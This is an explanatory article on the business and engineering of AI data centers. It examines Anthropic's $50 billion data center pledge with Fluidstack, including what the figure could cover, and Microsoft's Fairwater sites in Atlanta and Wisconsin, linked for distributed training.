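# Anthropic's $50 billion investment in US data centers

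## How AI companies obtained computing power before November 2025

Until November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, got its computing power from the big cloud companies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025). On 12 November it announced a $50 billion investment in American data centers, starting with sites in Texas and New York. It would build them with Fluidstack, a young company that sets up and runs data centers for AI developers. According to the same article, this was the first major build-out Anthropic had taken on directly.

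AI companies use computing power, or "compute," for training, which builds a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model for users. The compute used to train the most advanced models has grown about fivefold a year, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data center construction through satellite images and permits.

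### Inside a data center

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of accelerators, chips specialised for AI arithmetic. Nvidia sells the best-known kind, the graphics processor (GPU). Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon has one called Trainium. The chips sit in racks, cabinets a little over two metres tall, and one of Nvidia's standard racks holds 72 GPUs. Training a large model takes many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the network matters nearly as much as the chips. Amazon, for example, joins 64 Trainium2 chips into a single unit with very fast short links, and a second network connects those units within and between buildings.

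A rack like Nvidia's draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Nearly all of that turns into heat. Fans alone can't remove it, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to a water loop. Chillers or cooling towers outside then release the heat into the air. The electricity comes from the public grid, on-site gas turbines, or both, and diesel generators supply power during outages.

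The industry measures computing capacity in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Chip counts would be a poor measure, because a Trainium chip and an Nvidia chip do different amounts of work and each generation outperforms the last. A site's power supply limits how many chips of any kind it can run, and is hard to increase. One gigawatt would serve about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

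A data center's capacity in megawatts can refer to either its critical IT load, which is the power available to the computers, or its total facility power, which also includes cooling, lighting and losses in delivering the power. Epoch AI estimates that at peak, the total is about 1.4 times the IT load for a typical site. At that ratio, a site with 1,000 MW in total has about 714 MW for IT equipment. Servers use about 627 MW of that, including about 410 MW for their GPUs, and switches and management machines use the rest. Epoch AI assumes a ratio of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or "hyperscalers", which waste less power. Data centers' average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.

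### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of critical IT load, with $26 billion for servers and network equipment and $12 billion for the land, building and utility works. The cost per gigawatt of total facility power is lower, typically $30 billion, because some of that power does not go to IT equipment.

Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI itself used $44 billion in November 2025, and TechInformed gave an industry figure of about $50 billion that autumn. The split has varied less than the total. Computers took about two thirds in both of Epoch AI's versions, and *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports that the brokerage Bernstein assigned close to a third of spending to mechanical and electrical systems. Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to every type of chip, which is a weakness for Anthropic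 in particular because it relies heavily on chips from Amazon and Google, which negotiate prices with large customers privately.

Epoch AI estimates that a hypothetical 1 GW data center, owned by a hyperscaler and filled with Nvidia systems, would cost $8.5 million per megawatt each year, or $8.5 billion in total. The model spreads the price of each purchase over its working life and adds a charge for the capital tied up. Together these come to 24% of the price per year for servers and 13% for buildings. On the $38 billion split above, that is roughly $6.2 billion a year for the computers and $1.6 billion for the building. Electricity, at the model's 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, adds only about $0.6 billion. The result depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. If they last three years, the annual cost rises to about $13 billion, and if they last seven, it falls to $7 billion.

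Electricity is a small part of a data center's cost, but its availability determines where and when companies can build. A company with a gigawatt's worth of chips and no power to run them would lose about $17 million a day on the chips alone. A site with power available now is therefore worth much more than one with cheap power in three years.

### Renting, leasing and owning

An AI company can rent compute from a cloud company, lease a building and fill it with chips, or own everything.

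Renting computing power requires the least from a customer, because a supplier such as Amazon or Google has already bought the land, the building and the chips, and sells time on them. The price includes the supplier's profit, and the customer has to make its software run well on whatever hardware the supplier offers. The customer may also have to wait for capacity, since the supplier has other customers and large AI projects of its own.

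Under a lease, a developer finds a site with power, obtains the permits and constructs the building, mostly with borrowed money that the rent will repay. The tenant signs for a long period, often ten years, and chooses its own chips. The developer covers roughly a third of the capital cost, and the tenant covers the rest unless it can lease the chips as well. For example, Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, reported an August 2026 deal in which the investors Macquarie and GIC would fund and own a group of new American data centers while Anthropic paid rent. The long commitment is a danger for the tenant, because a ten-year lease can outlast two sets of chips, and a company that has overestimated its growth must keep paying for space it can't use.

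A company that owns both its data centers and the computers in them avoids paying a landlord's or cloud company's profit margin, and it can design chips, servers and buildings to fit one another, as Amazon does. But it has to spend about $38 billion per gigawatt up front, so this approach suits companies with large profits from other businesses.

| Route | Who pays up front | Who loses if demand falls short | Who chooses the chips and the design |
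|---|---|---|---|
| Rent from a cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company, except for what the customer has committed to buy | The cloud company |
| Lease a building and fill it | The landlord and its lenders for the building, the tenant for the chips | The tenant; the landlord and its lenders too if the tenant stops paying | The tenant for the chips, both for the building |
| Own everything | The owner | The owner | The owner |

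### Anthropic's suppliers and its rivals' plans

In autumn 2025 Anthropic rented its computing power, mainly from Amazon. Amazon had built a cluster called Project Rainier, which it fully opened that October with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. Amazon said this was more than five times the computing power used for Anthropic's previous models, and expected Claude to be using more than a million of the chips for training and inference by the end of the year. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Amazon had also invested $8 billion in Anthropic since the start of 2024, and that Rainier's Indiana campus, which then had seven buildings, cost $11 billion.

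That $11 billion looks low. Epoch AI expected the Indiana site to pass 1 GW of total power in January 2026, and a site that size should cost closer to $30 billion. The $11 billion most likely covers construction but not most of the chips, and the same may be true when other companies announce a data center with a single dollar figure.

Google was the other big supplier, and had been one since 2023. On 23 October 2025, Google Cloud (2025) announced that Anthropic would have access to up to one million TPUs in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. Anthropic was renting this capacity too. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic's Multi-Cloud AI Factory* described the company as operating entirely within Google's cloud. Anthropic also used a third platform, Nvidia's GPUs, and presented the mixture as a deliberate strategy, while confirming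 that Amazon remained its primary training partner.

Using several kinds of chip keeps a company from depending on one supplier, but its engineers must make the same models run well on each. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic to spend $50 billion on AI infrastructure via Fluidstack partnership*, wondered what Anthropic was paying for that flexibility, a cost not known outside the company.

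Anthropic's revenue left it little choice but to rent computing power. In November 2025 its run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was less than $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Anthropic later gave a figure of approximately $9 billion for the end of the year. One gigawatt of capacity in its own data centers would have cost about as much each year as Anthropic earned in revenue, before paying salaries.

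Anthropic's rivals were planning on a much larger scale. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had signed deals in 2025 that TechInformed estimated might cost over $1 trillion for about 26 GW of computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated that one campus in OpenAI's Stargate program, in Abilene, Texas, would cost $32 billion. It also forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would cost more than $100 billion by completion, and that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana would match the computing power of 5 million Nvidia H100 GPUs, the usual unit of comparison. Colossus 2, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was to reach the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s in 2026.

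These figures describe finished sites, but much of what they cover was still only planned in late 2025, and such plans sometimes shrink. The developer Crusoe, for example, had already cut its plan for the Goodnight data center in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four.

### Fluidstack and the bitcoin miners

Fluidstack is a neocloud, the industry's term for a newer company that builds or rents out AI computing capacity. César Maklary and Gary Wu founded it at Oxford University in 2017 as a marketplace for GPUs, which were hard for students to get. In ITPro's *Is the future of business AI specialized services?*, Mike McDonald, its vice president of product, said the company later began buying capacity from smaller cloud firms and from former cryptocurrency miners who owned GPUs, and reselling it to AI researchers. McDonald said the researchers didn't know how to use raw hardware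 and the crypto companies didn't know how to build an AI cloud.

Fluidstack says it had 10,000 GPUs online in January 2023 and 70,000 in June 2024. Customers then began to ask for private clusters. For Mistral, a French AI company, Fluidstack installed and ran 160 servers in a data center in Iceland. In February 2025 Fluidstack committed to a €10 billion, 1 GW supercomputer in France. This was a large sum relative to its revenue, which had grown from $1.8 million in 2022 to $66.2 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *FluidStack is in talks to raise $1B at an $18B valuation* (2026). Sources disagree on how much funding it had. The Next Web reported a $200 million round in February 2025, whereas SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Forbes, reported about $25 million in equity over two rounds, plus a $10 billion line of credit for construction.

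Fluidstack's old contacts with crypto companies became useful in a new way when AI companies began to want the kind of sites that bitcoin miners had. Miners run warehouses of specialised computers that compete to solve mathematical puzzles, and earn new bitcoins when they succeed. This uses a lot of electricity, so the larger miners had spent years securing big sites with heavy grid connections. A source quoted in Fortune (2025) said, "The only place where you can get power and size is the miners." The projects Epoch AI tracked took between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, and the research firm Gartner predicted that about 40% of existing AI data centers would hit their power limits in 2027.

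An AI data center can reuse a mining site's power connection, and often its permits, electrical equipment and construction crew. It can't use the mining computers, because AI needs different servers and networks, and racks as dense as Nvidia's also need liquid cooling. CoreWeave, which had once mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had shown how valuable switching from mining to AI could be. By September 2025 it was an AI cloud company with a market value of about $65 billion, and it had agreed to buy the bitcoin miner Core Scientific for $9 billion, though Core Scientific shareholders objected that the price was too low.

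In August 2025, Fluidstack leased more than 360 MW of data center capacity from the Bitcoin miner TeraWulf at Lake Mariner in western New York. The three ten-year leases are worth about $6.7 billion, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025). The rent is just under $1.9 million per megawatt a year, somewhat above the roughly $1.6 million that a building would cost its owner on Epoch AI's assumptions. The total rent is about $670 million a year, ten times Fluidstack's 2024 revenue.

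No lender would finance a building on Fluidstack's credit alone, so Google provided a backstop, a promise to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stopped paying. It guaranteed $3.2 billion of the TeraWulf leases. In September it guaranteed $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's obligations to another miner, Cipher Mining, under a ten-year lease in Colorado City, Texas, that Cipher expected to bring in $3 billion. Weiss (2025), in *Google backs $3 billion deal with Bitcoin miner*, reported that Google received 5.4% of Cipher's equity in return. Google had taken shares in TeraWulf on similar terms. It had a second motive, since these buildings could hold its TPUs instead of Nvidia's GPUs. Martin (2026), in *Questa startup che aiuta Google a sfidare Nvidia ora vale 18 miliardi*, even called Fluidstack the key to Google's strategy against Nvidia.

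Fluidstack had leased the New York and Texas sites before Anthropic made any announcement. Epoch AI later identified both sites as Anthropic's.

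## What Anthropic announced on 12 November 2025

Anthropic announced the investment in a news item headed "Anthropic invests $50 billion in American AI infrastructure". The company said the first data centers would be in Texas and New York, with "more sites to come". It also said the data centers would be custom built for its own workloads and that sites would come online throughout 2026.

That schedule was possible only because work had already begun. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026) reports that crews started clearing land in June 2025 at what turned out to be the New York site. Large data centers also open one building at a time, so a site can come online with a small part of its final capacity.

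Anthropic said it chose Fluidstack for its agility and "rapid delivery of gigawatts of power". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to spend $50B on US data center infrastructure* (2025) called the choice notable because larger providers such as CoreWeave were available, and suggested that Fluidstack's software for running GPU clusters might explain it. The sites Fluidstack held probably mattered more. The investment bank TD Cowen counted more than 7.4 GW of new American data center leases in the third quarter of 2025, more than in all of 2024. According to the Associated Press story *Anthropic says new $50B investment in data centers* (O'Brien, 2025), TD Cowen ranked Fluidstack third among companies leasing that space, behind Oracle and Google but ahead of Meta, Amazon and Microsoft.

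Anthropic expected the project to create about 800 permanent jobs and 2,400 construction jobs. Fluidstack (2025) added in its release that morning that the permanent jobs would pay nearly $144,000 on average, which implies a payroll of about $115 million a year. Neither company explained how it reached the job figures.

Anthropic cited demand for Claude to justify the size of the project. It had more than 300,000 business customers, and the number of large accounts, those worth over $100,000 each in run-rate revenue, had grown nearly sevenfold within a year. This growth is little help in judging whether Anthropic could afford $50 billion, because the company gave neither the number of large accounts nor its total revenue. Its run-rate revenue was below $9 billion, so the pledge equaled more than five years of revenue at that rate.

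### The appeal to the White House

Anthropic also said the project would help advance the goals of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Infrastructure is one of three pillars in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, which calls for faster permits, a stronger electricity grid and more workers trained to build the infrastructure. Data centers in Texas and New York broadly fit that aim. Keegan, in *Anthropic gets into the data center business, pledging $50 billion*, found the reference noteworthy because Anthropic's resistance to the use of Claude for surveillance had reportedly been irritating the White House.

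By then such announcements were common among American companies. Axios' *Corporate America enlists Trump to share U.S. investment news* (2025) described how companies combined fairly ordinary capital expenditure with plans for future years and presented the total as one big investment. The administration could take credit for it, and the companies hoped for goodwill or relief from tariffs. Some totals included older plans. Roche, a drug company that also pledged $50 billion, counted projects already planned or under way as part of that sum, according to the BBC's *The reality behind Trump's incredible investment claims*.

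Fluidstack's leases in New York and Texas predated the announcement, but Anthropic had never built data centers before, so it had no routine construction budget to present as new investment.

In March 2026 the Trump administration took credit for Anthropic's $50 billion by including it in the White House's list, *President Trump Has Secured Trillions of Dollars in New Investments* (2026). By then the government had banned Anthropic from federal agencies after a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of the company's technology, and Anthropic was suing. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the combination "weird" in FedScoop's *Trump administration is still touting a $50B Anthropic investment amid agency ban*. Inclusion on the list doesn't show that anyone had checked a pledge. One entry gives $1 billion as Hitachi's total investment in American energy infrastructure, but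 $457 billion as the cost of a transformer factory included in that total.

### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic did not disclose:

- the exact sites
- their capacity in megawatts
- the chips they would hold
- the source of their electricity
- the period over which it would spend the $50 billion
- who would supply the money.

O'Brien noted the same day that Anthropic had not given the locations or the source of electricity, but reported a good clue to the locations. TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner, had already disclosed that it was working with Fluidstack on Google-backed projects in Texas and on the New York shore of Lake Ontario. TeraWulf declined to comment.

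The New York buildings probably hold Google's TPUs, according to an estimate by Epoch AI. At the time of the announcement, SiliconANGLE reasonably suggested that the chips might be Nvidia's, because Fluidstack offered those on its website.

Anthropic gave dates for opening the sites but no period for spending the $50 billion. Johnson & Johnson had promised $55 billion over four years, and IBM $150 billion over five. Without a period, readers cannot work out Anthropic's annual spending or say when it would have broken its promise.

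SiliconANGLE pointed out that Anthropic was unprofitable and had raised about $33.7 billion from investors in total. Even if it had spent none of that, it would have been over $16 billion short of the $50 billion.

Anthropic was still looking for "more sites", so it had good reason not to tell landowners and utilities how much power it needed or how soon. It's harder to see why that would prevent it from saying whether it was buying or renting.

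### How much capacity $50 billion would buy

The costs per gigawatt in the previous section allow a rough estimate of the missing capacity figure. At the $44 billion per gigawatt of critical IT load that Epoch AI used in November 2025, $50 billion would pay for about 1.14 GW. It would pay for 1.32 GW at Epoch AI's later figure of $38 billion, and 1 GW at the industry figure of $50 billion. In November 2025, Epoch AI put a site's total power at around 1.3 times its IT load, so 1.14 GW of IT load would need about 1.5 GW in total.

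All of these estimates assume that the $50 billion covers the land, the buildings and one set of chips. They also assume that Anthropic's chips cost as much per watt as everyone else's, which may be wrong for TPUs. If the sum covers something else, the answer changes a great deal:

| What the $50 billion pays for | Assumed cost | Critical IT load |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and chips, bought outright | $38–50 billion per GW | 1.0–1.3 GW |
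| Buildings alone, bought outright | $12–14 billion per GW | 3.6–4.2 GW |
| Ten years' rent for buildings alone | just under $19 billion per GW, as in TeraWulf's leases | about 2.7 GW |
| Five years' use of buildings and chips | $8.5 billion per GW a year | about 1.2 GW |
| Ten years' use of buildings and chips | $8.5 billion per GW a year | about 0.6 GW |

The $8.5 billion in the last two rows is Epoch AI's figure for an owner. A tenant would also pay for the landlord's profit, so it would get somewhat less capacity for its money.

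Epoch AI projects that the New York site will cost $14.3 billion for 378 MW of IT power, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. This agrees with the estimate but is weak support for it, because the projection most likely rests on the same assumed cost per watt. Stronger evidence came in August 2026, when Epoch AI linked five sites to the project, with a combined 1.43 GW of critical IT load. At $38 billion per gigawatt, they would cost about $54 billion with their chips, which suggests that the $50 billion was roughly the full price of the project, including chips.

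Anthropic never gave a capacity for the project. It used the phrase "gigawatts of power" only to praise Fluidstack's abilities. Fierce Network's *What does Anthropic's $50B data center project mean for hyperscalers?* therefore left open whether the sites would reach the gigawatt scale that OpenAI was aiming for.

### What "investment" could mean

Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment but never said that it would own any buildings or chips, and the announcement doesn't contain the words "own", "buy" or "lease". "Anthropic invests $50 billion" is most naturally read as capital expenditure, where Anthropic buys buildings and chips, perhaps with borrowed money, and owns them afterwards. Bloomberg read it roughly this way, reporting that Anthropic planned to spend $50 billion to build data centers.

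The $50 billion could also be money Anthropic would pay others over many years. Fluidstack called it a "deal with Anthropic", which is how a supplier might describe the value of a customer's contract. Or it could be the total that everyone involved, including landlords and their lenders, would spend on construction and equipment. The announcement's opening sentence, "we are announcing a $50 billion investment", does not identify the investor, although the headline does.

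Anthropic's payments and its partners' spending can be largely the same money, counted at different times. If a landlord borrows $1 billion to put up a building and uses the tenant's rent to repay the loan with interest, adding the loan to the rent counts the building's cost twice.

The wording of the announcement allows all of these meanings. The best clue is its closing promise to keep using "cost-effective, capital-efficient approaches", since a company that rents needs less capital of its own. Anthropic's internal plans also suggest renting. According to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*, OpenAI projected about $235 billion in costs for training and running its models through 2028, and Anthropic planned to spend less than a third of that, or at most about $78 billion, even in its optimistic forecast. A $50 billion purchase would have used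 nearly two thirds of that amount before Anthropic paid Google and Amazon. The comparison is loose, because accountants spread the cost of a purchase over several years and Anthropic may have made the forecast before it settled the Fluidstack plan, but an outright purchase is still hard to fit into those numbers.

Anthropic also used "invest" broadly later on. In April 2026 it signed an agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity. Anthropic (2026) called this a major expansion of its "commitment to invest $50 billion", so it was willing to count capacity obtained from suppliers as investment. By August, Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion of debt that other companies had raised for chips and buildings Anthropic would lease.

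The announcement most likely meant that Anthropic would get about $50 billion worth of data centers built and pay for them gradually, while others put up most of the money. A critic can fairly object that few readers of the headline would have understood this. In Anthropic's defence, a long lease is a real commitment. A tenant that can't cancel bears much of the risk that an owner would, though it doesn't get the building at the end, and somebody does spend the $50 billion on American infrastructure.

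### How analysts and the press reacted

Much of the coverage treated the news as a step away from the cloud companies. Jack Gold, an analyst interviewed by Fierce Network, thought Anthropic and OpenAI mainly wanted control over their costs, the supply of computing power and the design of their systems. He added that they could also keep their model development confidential and would benefit politically. Sid Nag of the research firm Tekonyx argued that general-purpose cloud services might become too expensive or fit their workloads badly. Anthropic also had business customers to serve during a shortage of computing power, and Nag thought it didn't want to rely on the cloud companies for that. It would take a risk up front for a possibly lower cost per model later.

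Anthropic was becoming less dependent on Google's cloud service, but it still relied on Google in other ways. Google had guaranteed much of Fluidstack's rent at the New York site months earlier, and if Epoch AI is right about the chips, Google also designed them.

Other commentators worried about a bubble. They were concerned that AI developers, chip makers and data center companies were becoming financially entangled through deals with one another. They also worried that spending was growing faster than earnings. Semafor's *AI bubble fears grow as megadeals proliferate* (2025) had raised this in October over Anthropic's TPU deal with Google, which it valued at perhaps $35 billion. Microsoft announced its Atlanta data center on the same day as Anthropic's announcement, and O'Brien presented the two projects as signs that the industry was pressing ahead despite financial doubts and rising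 electricity bills.

Fortune (2025) published a more reassuring assessment the day after Anthropic's announcement. It judged AI to be in a boom but not yet a bubble, with share prices well below their dot-com peaks relative to earnings. It saw financing as the weak point because deals were becoming more complicated and somewhat riskier, and Oracle's effort to borrow $38 billion for data centers was among its examples. Anthropic's project belonged in this category too, since nobody outside the company knew how it would finance the project.

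Optimists could point to Anthropic's growth. Semafor reported that the company projected income of $26 billion by the end of 2026, and its run-rate revenue passed $30 billion by April of that year. This answers doubts about demand for Claude, though revenue growth alone does not make a company profitable.

Financial documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal gave some support to Anthropic's claim to be "capital-efficient". OpenAI expected an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028 and meaningful profits only by 2030, as Smith (2025) reported in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Will Lose $74 Billion the Same Year That Anthropic Breaks Even*, Anthropic expected to break even in 2028, and OpenAI had data center commitments of more than $1.4 trillion over eight years. That is 28 times Anthropic's pledge and over 50 times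 the roughly $25 billion of annualized revenue that OpenAI had reached by February 2026. Anthropic's $50 billion pledge was between five and six times its own revenue.

This comparison makes Anthropic look better because it sets one project against everything OpenAI had signed. Anthropic had also promised Google tens of billions of dollars and was the main user of Amazon's Project Rainier. "Capital-efficient" can also mean that a company gets more out of each chip, and Keegan did report that Anthropic had raised its profit margins by relying less on Nvidia. But the term can also describe a company that pays monthly for chips somebody else has bought, which keeps its own capital needs low but means it must keep paying if growth slows.

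## Microsoft's Atlanta and Wisconsin data centers, linked as one supercomputer

Microsoft had the money to buy its own chips, but it couldn't get enough electricity for them in one place. Its solution, presented on 12 November 2025, the day of Anthropic's announcement, was to connect a new data center near Atlanta to another in Wisconsin over a private fiber-optic network, so that both could work on a single job. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* calls the linked data centers its first "AI superfactory".

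The Atlanta site, in the suburb of Fayetteville, had been running since October. It was the second data center Microsoft had announced of a design it calls Fairwater. The first, in Mount Pleasant, south of Milwaukee, hadn't opened yet, and its computers only started up in the spring of 2026. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), an engineering post from the same day, nevertheless described Atlanta as already connected to Wisconsin, and GeekWire reported that Microsoft had linked the sites to operate as a unified system. The fiber between them may well have been in place by then.

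### Inside a Fairwater building

An ordinary cloud data center runs millions of separate programs for different customers, so a slow connection between two servers affects few of them. Microsoft designed Fairwater to run one program on hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs, where a slow connection can delay the whole program. Much of the design is therefore meant to keep the chips close together.

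The 72-GPU racks draw about 140 kilowatts each. Inside a rack, the GPUs exchange data at 1.8 terabytes per second and can use one another's memory. Between racks, each GPU's connection runs at only 0.1 terabytes (800 gigabits) per second. Signals also take longer to travel through longer cables, so Microsoft put the racks on two floors to bring them closer together. It then had to work out how to support a heavy upper floor and where to run the cables and coolant pipes.

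The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that one such building uses about 300 MW and holds more than 150,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts the part of the site that opened in October 2025 at 321 MW of critical IT load. Based on the rack figures, that is enough for about 2,300 racks, or 165,000 GPUs, which is close to SemiAnalysis's estimate.

Microsoft connects all of these GPUs through what it calls a single flat network. Large networks are normally built in tiers, with bottom switches that connect the computers and higher switches that connect the switches below them. Every tier adds delay, cost and parts that can break. Fairwater has only two. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) explains how two tiers can be enough. A switch with 64 ports of 800 gigabits per second can instead offer 512 ports of 100 gigabits per second,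 and each GPU then spreads its traffic over eight parallel networks. In each network, a bottom switch uses 256 ports for GPUs and 256 for the switches above it. Each top switch can connect to 512 bottom switches, so the network has room for 512 × 256, or about 131,000, GPUs. A conventional design would need three or four tiers for that many. Connecting the hundreds of thousands of GPUs that Microsoft cites in two tiers would require larger switches or some sharing of bandwidth.

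OpenAI developed the traffic rules for this network with Microsoft, Nvidia and other chip companies. Under these rules, the sender splits each transfer into small packets and sends them along hundreds of paths at once. If a path fails, the sender stops using it within microseconds, whereas a conventional network can take seconds or tens of seconds to recover. OpenAI has seen several connections fail briefly every minute during training, with no measurable effect on the job.

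The cooling liquid at Atlanta circulates in a closed loop, so almost none of it evaporates. Filling the loop took about as much water as 20 homes use in a year, and Microsoft expects that water to last at least six years. A very large chiller plant cools the liquid. This method saves water but generally takes more electricity than cooling by evaporation.

### Power from the grid alone

Microsoft left out the usual backup power for the GPUs at Atlanta: on-site generators, batteries to bridge the first moments of an outage, and a second power line to each rack. It chose the location for its reliable grid connection and said it could get 99.99% availability there for the price of 99.9%. That availability allows 53 minutes without power a year, compared with almost nine hours at 99.9%. Leaving out the backup equipment also let Microsoft open the site sooner.

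This is a reasonable risk for training, because a training job saves its progress regularly and can restart from the last save after an outage, losing some hours of work. Outages matter more for inference because people are waiting for answers, though a company with as many data centers as Microsoft can send their requests elsewhere. Microsoft may be taking less risk in Wisconsin. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* reports that satellite images from September 2025 showed backup generators beside the first building, although they may serve equipment other than the GPUs.

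Because the site depends on the grid, it also has to avoid disturbing it. In a large training job, all the GPUs calculate at the same time and then wait for data together, so the site's power demand can swing sharply. Microsoft smooths the swings by giving idle GPUs extra work, having the GPUs limit their own power, and storing energy on site. The extra work wastes electricity, which is one reason to add storage.

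### Why distance slows a training job

An AI model consists of numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them little by little. In the standard method for large jobs, called data parallelism, many groups of chips train the same model together:

1. Each group holds a complete copy of the model and receives its own slice of the training data.
2. It calculates how every parameter should change to do better on that slice.
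3. The groups send one another these changes and average them.
4. Every group applies the average, so all the copies stay identical, and the next round begins.

A training run repeats this many thousands of times. The averaging can't finish until the slowest group has delivered its changes, so the other groups wait. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said this is why a single bottleneck leaves all the other GPUs idle.

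Putting the groups in different states slows the exchange because each message takes longer to arrive and the connection carries less data per second than the cables inside a building.

The delay depends on distance. GeekWire put the sites roughly 700 miles (about 1,130 kilometers) apart. Light travels through ordinary glass fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a signal needs at least 5.6 milliseconds one way and 11 for a round trip. The actual delay is longer because cables don't run in straight lines and equipment along the way adds a little more. The same signal crosses 200 meters of cable inside a building in one microsecond.

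The bandwidth cost depends on the size of the model. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each change takes two bytes. A full set of changes is then 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. With two sites, each first averages its own changes and then sends one full set to the other. Over a connection of 100 terabits per second, that takes 0.16 seconds. If each round of calculation lasts five seconds, the chips would spend about 3% of their time waiting. Slower connections quickly become a problem:

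| Assumed speed of the connection | Time for one exchange, including 5.6 ms of delay | Share of time the chips wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 terabits per second | 0.02 seconds | 0.4% |
| 100 terabits per second | 0.17 seconds | 3% |
| 10 terabits per second | 1.6 seconds | 24% |
| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds | 76% |

Only the distance in this example comes from a report about the sites; the model size, the two bytes, the five-second rounds and all four speeds are assumptions. Microsoft has not said how fast the connection between Atlanta and Wisconsin is. Microsoft executive Scott Guthrie mentioned a "one petabit network" (1,000 terabits per second) in Patel's *Satya Nadella*, a podcast interview recorded at the Atlanta site, but he was talking about the link between neighboring buildings there.

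Microsoft said it had deployed 120,000 miles of fiber for its dedicated AI network, some of it new and some bought years earlier. That figure is little help in estimating speed, because telecom companies usually count each strand separately. A single 700-mile cable with 100 strands would count as 70,000 miles.

The delay has little effect in the table because the sites exchange data only once per round. It would matter much more if engineers divided the model itself between the sites, with part of every layer in each place, because the chips would then have to exchange intermediate results several times per layer. If we assume 100 layers and four exchanges per layer, the delay alone would add 2.2 seconds to every round, however much data the connection could carry. It therefore makes sense to divide the model only among nearby chips and to divide the training data between Atlanta and Wisconsin.

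Larger models would strain the connection more. Microsoft said its linked sites could support training models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. For a model with 100 trillion parameters, one exchange would take 16 seconds at 100 terabits per second. Each round of calculation would also take longer, but at that size Microsoft would probably need a much faster connection or a way to send less data.

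### Training with fewer exchanges

Researchers have found ways to send less data between sites. The best known is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many rounds without contacting the others. It then calculates how much its parameters have changed since the last exchange, and the sites average these changes. A second update rule applies the average to the shared model, with some momentum from earlier exchanges, which works much better than just averaging the copies. If the sites exchange data every 24 rounds instead of every round, they send a twenty-fourth as much in total.

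With this alone, the sites would still send everything in one burst. A later version divides the model into fragments and sends one fragment per round while the chips keep calculating. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, also stops the sites from waiting for each other. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back the result. If one site fails, the others keep training.

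In the example above, the 2 terabytes would become 24 fragments of about 83 gigabytes each. Each fragment could take a whole five-second round to arrive, so a connection of about 0.13 terabits per second would be enough, rather than the 100 assumed before. The Google team also compressed the changes from 16 bits per number to 4 with almost no loss of quality in a small model. This would cut the requirement by another three quarters, but going down to 2 bits ruined the results.

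The team also tested the method on a real network, training a model with 12 billion parameters on eight groups of chips spread across four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reported that the connections ran at only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was about as fast as with all the chips in one data center, while the standard method was more than ten times slower. The team acknowledged that this comparison is unfair to the standard method, because anyone planning to use it over long distances would first pay for more bandwidth.

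It is harder to tell whether the new method produces models as good as the standard one does. In Google's tests, the average scores were 64.1% with the new method and 64.4% with the standard one, a difference small enough to be noise. But the largest model in the team's quality comparisons had 9 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of the model in the example. Encouragingly, the new method did better relative to the standard one as training grew. Still, a developer would want more evidence than this before using it for a model that costs billions of dollars to train.

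Other researchers have been working on the remaining drawbacks. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies of the model stay slightly different after an exchange, which saves time and makes failures less disruptive. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) proposes checking the likely effect of an exchange before allowing it, because a large exchange can slow down customers' requests in data centers that train models and serve customers at once. Fairwater sites have to do both, so they could face the same conflict.

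Google's method needs so little bandwidth that data centers could use their existing connections. Microsoft instead built a network fast enough for what it called nearly real-time training across sites. That costs more, but it lets engineers keep using methods close to the standard one, which they know works for very large models. Microsoft hasn't said which method it uses. SemiAnalysis reports that Google had already trained Gemini 1 Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across multiple data centers.

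### Why Microsoft accepted the difficulty

Microsoft said it put the sites so far apart because of land and power. Russinovich said training the newest models now required the infrastructure of several data centers, and the work now had to be spread across different regions. This also spreads electricity demand across different parts of the grid.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the campus, in a Wisconsin village, would draw up to 3.3 GW by late 2027. Los Angeles draws 2.4 GW on average. Data centers typically use 60–80% of their capacity, so the campus would average 2.0 to 2.6 GW, about the same as the city.

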